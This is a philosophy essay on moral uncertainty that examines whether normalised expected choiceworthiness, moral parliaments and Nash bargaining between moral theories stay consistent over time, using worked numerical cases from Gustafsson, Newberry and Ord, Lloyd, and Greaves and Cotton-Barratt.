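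Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which rescales each theory so that its best available option scores the same as every other theory's best, and its worst the same as every other theory's worst, before applying MEC. MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which subtracts a theory's average score from each option and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Both are meant to give equally credible theories equal influence. An arbitrary exchange rate between theories can fail to do this. If we equate total and average utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real decision about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. Average utilitarianism will determine almost all of them if we equate the two in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead.

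In Case Two, with only two options at each node, these differences between the rules vanish.

| Rule | Score for up | Score for down |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Option (chance of being right) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Borda rule | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Range normalisation, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance normalisation | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The scores are the same at both nodes, so all four rules send the agent up twice and all four violate plan dominance.

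The two normalising rules have a fault we have already seen: their exchange rate between theories changes with new information, and MEC is not guaranteed to be consistent over time when that happens. At node a, the options differ by one unit on T1 and three on T2, so making those differences equal counts one unit on T1 as worth three on T2. At node b, the differences are the other way round, so one unit on T1 is worth a third of a unit on T2. The agent's exchange rate therefore changes by a factor of nine between the two nodes.

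When the exchange rate between theories depends on the menu, an agent's choice can also change without any news about morality. Suppose Alice has credence 0.52 in Near and 0.48 in Far. She can go to a restaurant (1 on Near, 0 on Far), buy nets (0 on Near, 1 on Far) or drop the money down a drain (0 on both). Under variance normalisation, she goes to the restaurant. Then an equally good restaurant opens. Near's scores are now 1, 1, 0 and 0, which are more spread out than Far's 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the rule shrinks Near's units relative to Far's. Measured from the drain, either restaurant scores 1.04 and the nets score 1.11, so Alice buys the nets instead. Gustafsson objects that a duplicate option shouldn't affect what a conscientious person does. He adds that weighting options by their probability doesn't help, since the duplicate brings extra weight of its own.

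The Borda rule has a better defence than the other rules. MacAskill and colleagues support it partly with a condition they call Updating Consistency. Under this condition, raising one's credence in a theory, and lowering the others in proportion, must not make the overall ranking worse according to that theory. Some voting rules fail this, including the Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the option whose heaviest head-to-head defeat is smallest. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a military commander who divides her credence among five theories and has four ways of getting aid through enemy territory. Under Simpson–Kramer, she should at first give her soldiers heavier weapons. When her credence in the most strongly non-consequentialist theory rises from 1/16 to 5/20, she should instead bomb a munitions factory, which that theory ranks lower. Under the Borda rule, the same change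 moves her from bombing a hospital, that theory's last choice, to giving her soldiers heavier weapons, its second choice.

Updating Consistency applies to a fixed set of options before and after an update, so it does not prevent all the trouble that can arise when credences change. The Borda rule satisfies it but still fails in Case Two, where the options differ between the two nodes.

MacAskill and colleagues could fairly answer that they never meant the Borda rule for Case Two. They reserve it for theories that only rank outcomes, while Gustafsson assumes throughout that theories also measure differences in value. A ranking of the outcomes 5, 4 and 1 wouldn't determine whether a 0.6 chance of the best and a 0.4 chance of the worst was better than the middle one for certain, because the gamble would have no expected value of 3.4 to compare with 4. This answer defends the Borda rule for theories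 that only rank outcomes, but it doesn't defend variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues designed for theories that do measure differences.

### Case Four

In Case Two, what is at stake depends on which theory the new argument supports. This is strange, because reading an argument doesn't normally change the reader's options. Gustafsson concedes that this may seem unrealistic and gives a longer example without this feature.

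In Case Four, the agent again starts with credence 1/2 in each theory and learns which theory a new argument supports. Then a random event with even odds decides which of two choices the agent faces. Going down is worth 6 on both theories in either choice.

| Coin | Up on T1 | Up on T2 | Down on both | Choice if T1 is favourite | Choice if T2 is favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 7 | 1 | 6 | Up | Down |
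| Tails | 1 | 7 | 6 | Down | Up |

The coin is independent of the argument, so the agent faces the same prospects whichever theory gains support. With a shift of 0.1, My Favourite Theory leads to a plan that yields, on T1, an average of 6.5 (from 7 and 6) when T1 is the favourite and 3.5 (from 6 and 1) when T2 is. The plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 on T1, and it is also worth 5.3 on T2. Always going down is worth 6 on each theory. The four other rules make the same choices at all four choice nodes, so they lose the same amount.

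This version holds for any shift smaller than a third, so it is even more general than Case Two. It also removes the suspicion that the argument relies on an unusual link between moral facts and the agent's circumstances.

### Must every such rule fail?

Gustafsson thinks the problem affects all rules that avoid comparisons between theories. Without comparisons, we can say only that in Case One two theories disagree about two options and one theory is slightly more credible. A conscientious person then has little choice but to follow the more credible theory and go up. Node a of Case Two presents the same options, values and credences. By separability, the agent must go up there too, because what might have happened at node b makes no difference. By symmetry, the agent also goes up at node b, and going up at both nodes violates plan dominance. A rule that avoids comparisons must therefore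 give up either separability or plan dominance.

The first step is well motivated. When a theory's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, and there are only two options, we can always assign 1 to the better option and 0 to the worse. This removes the difference between a gain of one and a loss of three, leaving only the ranking and the credences. Voting theory gives some further support, because simple majority is the only rule for two candidates that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, lets one extra vote break a tie and never makes a candidate lose by gaining a vote.

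Someone could still reject the step. A cautious agent might require more than a slight edge before acting on a theory that another theory opposes, and might stay with T1 until its credence in T2 reached, say, 0.9. But Gustafsson's conclusion doesn't need the step in this form. It holds for any rule that follows T1 at one credence and T2 at another, where neither credence is 0 or 1. We can build a tree in which new evidence will bring the agent to one of those two credences. At each node, following the rule gains one unit on the theory it follows and loses some larger number on the other. If T1 is true, the agent still has some chance of reaching the node where it follows T2. If the loss there is large enough, the plan is worse on T1 than doing the opposite at both nodes. The same holds for T2. If the favoured theory has credence 0.9 at each node, a loss of ten units is enough, because 0.9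 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. The rule can't adapt to the size of the loss, because its only inputs are a ranking and a credence.

Tossing a coin to settle the conflict doesn't help either. An agent that did this at both nodes of Case Two would expect 3.7 on each theory, still short of 4. A rule that permits both options whenever theories disagree never forces the agent into the worse plan, but it still permits that plan, and it offers no guidance even to someone with credence 0.99 in one of the theories.

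A single-theory agent, which follows T1 whatever its credence, avoids the dilemma. It goes up at node a and down at node b, a plan worth 4.6 on T1 and 2.8 on T2, and no other plan is better on both theories. The agent satisfies plan dominance and separability without comparing any units, but only because moral evidence no longer affects what it does. The dilemma therefore applies to every agent that lets its credences guide it through a conflict between theories and cannot compare what is at stake.

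### Rescaling over all possible options

If the trouble comes from rates that vary with the available options, we might set the rates using a fixed set of options. One proposal is to rescale each theory over all possible options in all possible situations.

Gustafsson's first objection is that the calculations fail. There seem to be infinitely many possible options, so most of them beat infinitely many others and lose to infinitely many others. Their Borda scores are then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Range normalisation needs a best and a worst option, but total utilitarianism has neither, since there could always be more happiness or more suffering. The variance of such a theory can also be undefined.

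MacAskill and colleagues place a measure over the space of options, so that each region of it counts for a limited amount and an unbounded theory can have a finite variance. If the measure reflects how likely the agent now thinks it is that various options will be available, Gustafsson says, it will change as the agent's circumstances change, and the old problem returns. MacAskill and his co-authors instead suggest using a fundamental prior, the probabilities the agent would start from before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent ought to do now should depend on the priors they had in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies the measure apart from the theory's need for one.

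A measure that follows current expectations makes the exchange rates between theories drift, which brings back inconsistency. A fundamental prior avoids this by fixing each theory's unit permanently. An agent that applied MEC with those units would satisfy both plan dominance and separability. The objections to the prior concern its justification, not whether the agent would keep to its plans.

A more modest proposal is to rescale over all the plans available from the start of the tree. In Case Two, this avoids a dominated plan. The four plans range from 2.8 to 4.6 on both theories, and going down at both nodes has the highest average. But the agent then goes down at node a partly because of what it could have done at node b, which it can no longer reach. Another agent with the same credences and the same two options, but without that history, would go up. This violates separability, and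 Gustafsson sees no reason to privilege the first node of a tree over later ones.

### Looking for a rate that isn't arbitrary

No one seems to have replied directly to Gustafsson's argument in print since 2022. The natural response would be to find a principled exchange rate between theories, and he considers two attempts to do so.

Stefan Riedener has adapted a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose an agent's overall judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty obey the axioms of expected utility theory and never go against a verdict that all the theories share. Then those judgements can be represented as an expected value in only one way, and that representation gives the exchange rates between theories. Gustafsson replies that many different sets of judgements would meet these conditions, each with its own exchange rates, and the agent has no way to tell which set to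 have. He also raises a worry, which he credits to MacAskill, that the method requires the agent to have these judgements already, when agents consult a rule for moral uncertainty to find out what to judge.

The second attempt supposes that all moral theories measure value on one universal scale. Comparisons then make sense, but the agent has to divide its credence arbitrarily. On a universal scale, there can be two versions of utilitarianism that rank everything identically, with every difference in value larger on the second, which Gustafsson calls an amplified variant. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally, so the agent has no basis for dividing its credence between them. Yet the division can change what the agent chooses. If Alice placed all of her original 0.45 credence in a version of Far with differences three times as large, four nets would score 13.5 against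 11.7 for lunch and two nets, and she would no longer split her money.

Makins (2025) keeps the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty but gives a role to the agent's own preferences, which result from a compromise between self-interest and moral commitment. These preferences might determine how much each theory's verdicts count for a particular person. The rate between theories would then depend on the agent rather than on the theories, and it would protect the agent from Case Two only while the compromise lasted.

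The universal scale may do better here. If no argument favours one version of Far over its amplified variant, then an essay supporting Far raises Alice's credence in both by the same proportion. Her initial division of credence between them may have been arbitrary, but the essay doesn't change it, so the average rate at which she trades Far against Near stays the same too.

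## Is a moral parliament consistent over time?

A moral parliament doesn't compare the theories' units either, but the stakes can still affect its decisions because its delegates can trade. A delegate can concede a decision that matters little to its theory in return for one that matters more. If delegates kept to such trades across a whole decision tree, the parliament might avoid the dominated plans that My Favourite Theory and the Borda rule lead to.

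### How the parliament works

Bostrom (2009) sketched the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, and described it as a metaphor that seems to get things roughly right. He had been working on the idea with Toby Ord, and Newberry and Ord (2021) later gave a fuller account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In the simplest version, there are 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. Before a vote, the delegates negotiate, and they can trade votes on different motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option.

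Newberry and Ord favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In Alice's original choice, Near has 55 delegates and Far has 45. If each delegation votes for its favourite, the restaurant wins with probability 0.55 and the four nets with probability 0.45. That lottery is worth 5.5 on Near and 4.5 on Far. Lunch and two nets is worth 9 on Near and 5 on Far, so both delegations do better by voting for it, and it wins with all 100 votes. A simple majority vote would give Near's delegates no reason to compromise.

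A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost no delegates voted for. To avoid this, both Bostrom's version and the later one have the agent do whatever gets the most votes, while the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide. Delegates for a minority theory therefore keep their bargaining power. For example, Bostrom imagines someone with credence 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism, who might live selfishly except for donating part of their income to research on existential risks.

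Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare, 30 also care about vertebrates, 10 care about all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 0.5 chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it. This is their judgement, as the example doesn't include enough detail to calculate the result.

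They also think the parliament resists fanaticism, the tendency of MEC to follow very improbable theories on which the stakes are enormous. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate an agent's choices under MEC, even at a tiny credence. In a parliament it would have very few seats, however high the stakes were on that theory.

### A new parliament for each decision

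Newberry and Ord suppose that the parliament appears mid-session whenever a suitable decision comes up, with its options and credences already given. Nothing carries over from one sitting to the next.

They consider the resulting intransitivity a major theoretical defect. One majority of delegates can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The theories in the hospice example produce such a cycle, so a parliament that met anew for each of the broker's offers would accept all three.

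Newberry and Ord consider intransitivity almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to factual uncertainty is problematically reckless, problematically timid or intransitive. But they acknowledge that a parliament that meets separately for each decision can produce a sequence of decisions that every theory ranks below another available sequence.

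In Case Two, for example, going up at a node gains one unit on the theory that the new argument supports and loses three on the other. Suppose a parliament with equal seats votes on whole plans before the argument arrives. T1's delegates would like to go up only at node a, and T2's only at node b. A lottery between those two plans is worth 3.7 on each theory. Going down at both nodes is worth 4 on each, so all the delegates vote for that. If the argument then supports T1, a new parliament sits at node a with 60 delegates for T1 and 40 for T2. It has only two options and no other issue to trade on, so it votes to go up. The parliament at node b would do the same. The agent therefore goes up at whichever node it reaches, a plan worth 3.4 on each theory, and abandons the one its delegates would have adopted unanimously.

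Compromises can also be costly when decisions repeat. Newberry and Ord count it in the parliament's favour that some versions can choose a middling option that MEC wouldn't recommend at any exchange rate. Suppose one option is worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is the reverse, and a third is worth 4 on both. An agent that faces this choice twice and compromises both times gets 8 on each theory. Choosing each extreme once would have given 10 on each. (With equal seats, delegates who maximise expected value would refuse this compromise even in a single sitting, because the lottery between the extremes is worth 5 to each side. Only more cautious delegates, or a different voting rule, would select it.)

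### A trade over two issues

Trading votes across decisions should solve this. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 in Near and 0.5 in Far. In June she will decide whether to spend her holiday with her grandmother, as Near recommends, or volunteering abroad, as Far recommends. In December she will decide whether to spend her bonus on her family, as Near recommends, or on strangers, as Far recommends. Winning the holiday decision is worth 10 to Near's delegates and 1 to Far's. Winning the bonus decision is worth 1 to Near's delegates and 10 to Far's. Losing either decision is worth 0.

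With equal seats, each separate vote is a tie, and we can suppose a coin toss breaks it. Each side then has an even chance of winning each issue, so each expects half of 10 plus half of 1, which is 5.5. If Far's delegates concede the holiday in return for the bonus, each side gets 10.

| What happens | Value on Near | Value on Far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes on both issues | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Both sides keep to the trade | 10 | 10 |
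| Near wins the holiday, then contests the bonus | 10.5 | 5 |

By December the holiday is over, and Near's delegates no longer need anything from Far's. They get nothing from the bonus if they honour the deal, but have an even chance of winning something worth 1 to them if they vote for their own side, so they break the deal. Far's delegates can foresee this in June. If they conceded the holiday, they would give up an even chance of something worth 1 to them and gain nothing in December, so they contest it, and both sides are back to an expected value of 5.5.

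This is a clearer case of inconsistency than Case Two, because Alice learns nothing new between the two votes. In June the trade is the best plan available, but in December a new parliament has no reason to carry it out. MEC reaches the same division without any promises. At any fixed exchange rate where one unit on Far is worth between a tenth of a unit and ten units on Near, Alice visits her grandmother and gives her bonus to strangers.

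Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a similar failure within a single decision. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Her utilitarian representative wants to fund a fertility programme, and her anti-natalist representative wants to fund contraception. If they split her money equally, the two programmes cancel out. Both would prefer to spend it all on malaria nets, but whatever the anti-natalist does, the utilitarian prefers to fund fertility. Jane's representatives need a way to commit to the nets, just as Alice's delegates need a commitment that lasts from June to December. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think that an agent facing several choices should, at first sight, give priority in each one to the theories for which more is at stake. The trade between Alice's delegates would do this if it held.

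If we gave the parliament a memory and a rule that delegates must keep their promises, the delegates might realize that the lottery is only pretended. Newberry and Ord admit that real delegates would notice the deception over time, but reply that we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. Suppose Near keeps 55 seats to Far's 45, and they contest ten decisions without reaching a deal. Far's delegates think they have a 0.45 chance each time, but they lose every vote. In a real lottery, the chance of ten straight losses would be about 1 in 400. We would therefore have to stipulate that the delegates remember their promises but not how earlier votes turned out.

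### One parliament for everything

The other possibility is to convene the parliament once, to settle every decision the agent might ever face. Newberry and Ord agree that this would eliminate dominated sequences. They object that such a complex decision would be intractable, so the parliament would offer little or no practical guidance.

A moral parliament also faces a problem in principle, because the delegates' seats depend on Alice's credences, and those change. If her initial credences determine all her later decisions, she becomes a frozen-credence agent. To avoid this, the delegates could bargain over policies that specify what to do after each possible change in her credences, weighing each change by its probability.

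This works well for Alice's essay. The policy of following the essay is worth about 8.2 on Near and 8.9 on Far, which is much better for both delegations than the lottery between the restaurant and the nets. Each delegation assumes its own theory is true, so it expects the essay to favour its side.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* uses the same idea to show that moral evidence has value in a bargaining model. In his model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's credence in that theory. Without further evidence, two representatives would agree on a compromise worth 900 to each. If the agent pays an infallible oracle to name the true theory, each representative expects to receive all the resources, worth 1,000 minus the fee. Both therefore favour consulting the oracle at any fee below 100.

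Policies of this kind can still leave the agent acting on a theory it has almost stopped believing. Suppose that between June and December Alice will hear an argument that raises her credence in one theory to 0.95, and the argument is equally likely to favour either theory. The delegates could agree that Near wins the holiday and Far wins the bonus whatever happens, which is worth 10 to each side. Or they could agree that Near still wins the holiday but the bonus goes to whichever theory the argument favours. This second deal is worth 10.95 to Near's delegates and 9.5 to Far's, so Near's delegates prefer it and Far's prefer the unconditional deal.

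If they settle on the unconditional deal and the argument favours Near, Alice has to give her bonus to strangers for the sake of a theory in which she has credence 0.05. A new parliament would have 95 delegates for Near and would overturn the decision at once. Alice can keep to her original plan only by never convening the parliament again. (Delegates able to make lasting deals could even adopt a single goal for her to pursue from then on.)

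Alice therefore faces a dilemma. If the parliament takes one decision at a time, it misses trades that are better according to every theory. If it settles everything at once, it can produce a plan that she has good reason to reject once her credences have changed.

### Wei Dai's puzzle

Changes in factual beliefs also cause problems. In 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a puzzle about deals made before we know how large the universe is. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but today's best guess is on the order of 10¹²⁰ operations.

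Dai imagines two people at a time when both possibilities seemed open. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it fairly steeply. They give probability 0.5 to the small universe and 0.5 to one that can support at least 3↑↑↑3 operations. That number is a tower of exponents, all 3s, more than seven trillion levels high. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

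Eve expects to gain half of $1 million minus half of $100,000, or $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same amount, but he thinks money matters far more in the large universe, where there is much more to achieve. The deal is good for him if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one.

Delegates in a moral parliament could make similar deals. Those who care most about the far future would trade their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. We now seem to live in a small universe, so the other delegates would control the parliament. An agent who had used a parliament all along would have stopped caring much about the far future, even though a universe of 10¹²⁰ operations still contains a vast amount of value.

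Dai had never made such a deal, but still seemed to care about the far future. Under updateless decision theory, which Dai helped to develop, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation. This suggests that an agent in Dai's position should act as if its delegates had made the deal. Dai found this conclusion counterintuitive and returned to it in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, conceding that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument.

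### Which deals should the agent honour?

In a comment on Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*, an essay about bargaining between moral theories, Harry Lloyd says that an agent that honours the old deals would be governed by the "dead hand" of its past evidence. He suggests that an agent should honour only the deals its representatives would have made earlier with the evidence it has now. With that evidence, the utilitarian representatives in Dai's puzzle would have known that the universe was small. They would have gained nothing by giving up influence there, so there would have been no deal to honour.

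Lloyd turns this into a procedure. At each decision, the agent builds a new model of all the decisions it has faced so far, including the present one. It works out what contracts its representatives would have made if they had had its current evidence and credences from the start. It then does what those contracts prescribe for the present decision.

This preserves Alice's trade. In December she has the same evidence and credences as in June, so her new model contains the same contract, and Far wins the bonus. Near's delegates can't break the deal, because December's decision is no longer a fresh vote. In a similar example from Lloyd, with two rounds of spending, two equally credible theories each get 750 without a contract and 1,100 with one.

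The procedure is less successful when the agent learns something. In another of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in T1 and T2 has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of another 100 later. The later money has two possible uses, and the one T2 favours would be a serious harm according to T1. T1's representative insures against this by letting T2's representative decide how to spend all of the first 100 units. In return, T2's representative promises that, if the second 100 units arrive, it will put 25.21 of its 50-unit share towards the use T1 favours. The contract raises expected value from 0 to 35.71 on T1, and from 100 to 114.71 on T2.

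Then the second 100 units arrive. If the representatives had known this would happen, they would have agreed to transfer only 5.04 units, so Lloyd says the agent should now transfer that amount. He thinks T1 shouldn't benefit from the agent's earlier ignorance. But T1's representative would have rejected the contract if it had foreseen this revision, because with a transfer of 5.04 units the arrangement has an expected value of about −33 on T1, which is worse than no contract. In Lloyd's model, the representatives sign because they believe the agent will rigorously enforce contracts about later decisions, so the agent's first choice depends on a belief that its second choice will show to be false.

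We could argue that the revision is unfair to nobody. As with the impatient theory in the earlier discounting example, T1 doesn't benefit when the agent acts on it, so nobody is owed compensation for T1's premium. But the agent still departs from its plan to transfer 25.21 units if the money came, since it now transfers only 5.04.

Lloyd treats changes in credence in the same way. Suppose Alice spent her holiday with her grandmother under the original trade, and her credence in Near then rose to 0.95. Her December model gives Far's representative only 5% of each decision from the outset. That representative would have traded its small claim on the holiday for a larger share of the bonus. If the two sides settle halfway between the smallest and largest shares both would accept, Far gets about 30% of the bonus. This is much more sensible than giving all the money to a theory she now considers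 very unlikely, though it departs from the deal she made in June.

In Case Two, the procedure doesn't help. An agent at node a never faces node b, so its model contains no second decision for the representatives to trade on. Lloyd settles choices between indivisible options by a lottery in proportion to credence, unless the representatives agree on something else. The agent would therefore go up with probability 0.6 at whichever node it reached. This is worth 3.64 on each theory, less than the 4 it could get by going down at both nodes.

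Tom and Eve's deal is the clearest example of what the agent gives up. Suppose they represent two theories in which an agent has equal credence, and that on Tom's theory a dollar does one unit of good in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one. Before anyone knows the universe's size, the deal is worth 49.5 million units on Tom's theory and $450,000 on Eve's. Under Lloyd's proposal, the agent never carries out the deal, because Tom's representative would have refused to sign it in the small universe and Eve's would have refused in the large one. The agent's plan is therefore worse on both theories than another plan it could have followed.

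People can share the risk of a fact that is already settled, such as the size of the universe, if they don't yet know it. For example, a house buyer can take out title insurance in case someone else turns out to have had a claim on the property before the sale. If the insurer could later revise the policy to what both sides would have agreed had they known the truth, it would never pay out, and nobody would buy the insurance.

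An agent using MEC can escape Dai's conclusion here without a deal, but with a drawback. If it counts one unit on Eve's theory as worth between one and 1,000 units on Tom's, it spends its money Eve's way in the small universe and Tom's way in the large one, much as the deal required. At a rate below one, it follows Tom's theory in both universes. Each of these fixed rates avoids a dominated plan, but none lets both theories keep a share of the money in the small universe.

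Lloyd's proposal therefore preserves trades across decisions when the agent learns nothing between them, but not trades that insure one theory against what the agent might learn. If Tom's and Eve's representatives understood this at the start, both would vote to make their deal irrevocable.

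## Is bargaining between moral theories consistent over time?

A moral parliament's decisions depend on its voting rules and on the promises its delegates can make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and settle the bargaining with a formula, the credence-weighted Nash product. This formula selected lunch and two nets in Alice's first choice. An agent that uses the formula needs a disagreement point but no exchange rate.

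### The Nash product and the disagreement point

With two theories, the product for an option a is

N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁(a) is option a's choiceworthiness on the first theory, d₁ is the disagreement point's value on that theory, and p₁ is the agent's credence in it. Each further theory adds a factor. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. Lotteries between options count as options too.

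Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so it never changes the choice. It also doesn't matter whether the agent counts two identical copies of a theory separately or together, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5.

If two theories rank two options in opposite ways, and the disagreement point is as bad as the worse option on each theory, we can score each theory's better option as 1 and its worse option as 0. A lottery that selects the first theory's better option with probability x has the product x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p), where p is the agent's credence in that theory. The product peaks where p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is at x = p. The agent therefore chooses each theory's better option with probability equal to its credence in that theory. Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, apply this to someone who has credence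 0.9 that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and credence 0.1 that it is seriously wrong. Under this rule, the person should eat meat with probability 0.9, while under MEC they should probably refrain.

Moral theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point gives the best results, and list some natural candidates. One is the anti-utopia point, which combines the worst available value on each theory. Another is the random-dictator point, a lottery in which each theory's top-ranked option is chosen with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. A third kind, such as doing nothing, doesn't depend on how the theories value the options.

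The candidate points can lead to different choices. In Alice's first choice, the anti-utopia point, which led to lunch and two nets, is 0 on both theories. The random-dictator point is the parliament's lottery, worth 5.5 on Near and 4.5 on Far. Relative to that point, lunch and two nets gains 3.5 on Near but only 0.5 on Far, for a product of about 1.46. Alice can raise the product to about 1.70 with a lottery that has a 0.12 chance of four nets and a 0.88 chance of lunch and two nets.

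Greaves also mentions an unsolved problem with theories on which all outcomes are equally good. No option gains anything on such a theory, so every product is zero. An argument that raised Alice's credence in such a theory from 0 to 0.01 would leave her with almost no guidance.

### Aversion to moral risk

The option with the largest product also has the largest logarithm of the product, which is

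p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂)

Like MEC, the Nash rule averages across theories, but it averages the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so an extra unit counts for less on a theory whose gain is already large. Someone who valued money this way would turn down a fair bet, and an agent following the Nash rule is similarly reluctant to bet on one theory being true.

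Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two equally credible theories and two equally likely states of the world. Act a yields 2 on T1 and 1 on T2 in the first state, and the reverse in the second. Act b yields 2 on T1 and 1 on T2 in both states. At an exchange rate of one to one, MEC ranks the acts equally, because each averages 1.5. But act a has an expected value of 1.5 on both theories, while act b has 2 on T1 and 1 on T2. With the disagreement point at zero, the products are 1.5 for a and √2, or about 1.41, for b.

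This aversion might seem to explain why people divide their donations. For example, James has a fixed sum to give to charity and doesn't know how to weigh poverty relief against animal welfare. If the good done according to each theory is proportional to the money spent, MEC gives everything to one cause unless the two tie, while the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point divides the money in proportion to his credences.

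But the Nash rule rates splitting the money no better or worse than tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss instead, so they don't think the rule captures what those people want. Greaves adds that people are just as inclined to hedge when they are uncertain about facts, where the Nash rule doesn't recommend hedging.

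### Jenny's two choices

Jenny can kill one person or let two die. She can also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but the use of the money matters far more. On the common-sense theory, killing is much worse than letting die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give these values.

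| Jenny's plan | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, because the two theories are equally credible and conflict on both choices. The four plans are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 according to both theories.

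Now suppose Jenny bargains over both choices together. The anti-utopia point is −10 on each theory. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk is worth 9 on each, a gain of 19, which gives a product of 19. A coin toss between the first and last plans gains only 10 on each, and either of those plans alone has a product of zero. Jenny therefore lets two die and reduces extinction risk. Using the random-dictator point instead leads to the same choice.

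If the choices come a month apart, this difference makes her inconsistent. In the first month she adopts the joint plan and lets two die. When the money arrives, she has two options left. Reducing extinction risk is worth 9 on both theories, while the other option is worth −10 on the utilitarian theory and 10 on the common-sense theory. If she bargains afresh, the anti-utopia point is now −10 and 9. Reducing extinction risk with probability x has the product √(19x × (1 − x)), which is largest at x = ½. She therefore tosses a coin, and the expected value of her plan falls from 9 to −0.5 on the utilitarian theory and rises from 9 to 9.5 on the common-sense theory, although she has learned nothing new. If the utilitarian representative had foreseen this, it would have insisted on a coin toss for both choices, which is worth 0 to it rather than −0.5. The deal then fails much as the trade over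 Alice's holiday and bonus did.

Jenny can avoid the reversal if she keeps the original disagreement point and continues to score whole plans, including what she did in the first month. Reducing extinction risk then still gains 19 on each theory, while helping the homeless gains 0 on one and 20 on the other, so she keeps to the plan. This works in general because the Nash rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the best option in a larger set remains best when other options drop out, provided the disagreement point stays the same. However, this approach violates separability, because Jenny's choice now depends on options she can no longer reach. Someone with the same credences who faced only the second choice would toss a coin.

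Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different objection to the example. Since a single bargain over a whole lifetime is impractical, a usable rule has to give roughly the same answers when we consider a few decisions at a time as when we consider them all together. They call this the problem of small worlds and say MEC avoids it when every theory treats the decisions as separable. Under MEC, Jenny should let two die and reduce extinction risk at any exchange rate between 1/19 and 19, whether she considers the choices separately or together.

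Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the size of the problem need not be arbitrary, because an agent should bargain over all the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on two choices together, so she should bargain over both. This principle, which they call decisionism, is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't make Jenny keep to the plan. A month later, she can decide only on plans for the money, so by the same principle she should bargain over those alone.

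They also note, citing work by Lloyd, that MEC has the small-worlds problem when it sets exchange rates by normalising the theories. In Jenny's case, for example, both choices are ties if she rescales each one separately so that the theories have equal ranges, but the compromise wins if she rescales over the four plans.

### Tossing the coin again

Even with a fixed disagreement point, the Nash rule can lead an agent to abandon a plan after a chance event. Suppose an agent can build either a clinic or an animal sanctuary on a plot of land. The clinic is worth 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, and the sanctuary is worth 0 on T1 and 1 on T2. The agent has credence ½ in each theory, and the disagreement point is zero on both.

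| Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctuary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent tosses the coin, and it lands on the clinic. The coin provides no moral evidence, so the agent's credences stay the same. It can still build the clinic, build the sanctuary or toss again. Tossing again has the highest product, so the agent does that, and it would have done the same if the coin had landed on the sanctuary.

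If each toss causes a delay that reduces the value of either building by 1%, the agent still prefers to toss again. Tossing is worth 0.495 on each theory, while choosing either building gives a product of zero. After 69 tosses, the agent has lost about half the value of the land on both theories. If a deadline eventually stopped the tossing, the two buildings would tie and the rule would permit the agent to follow the last toss.

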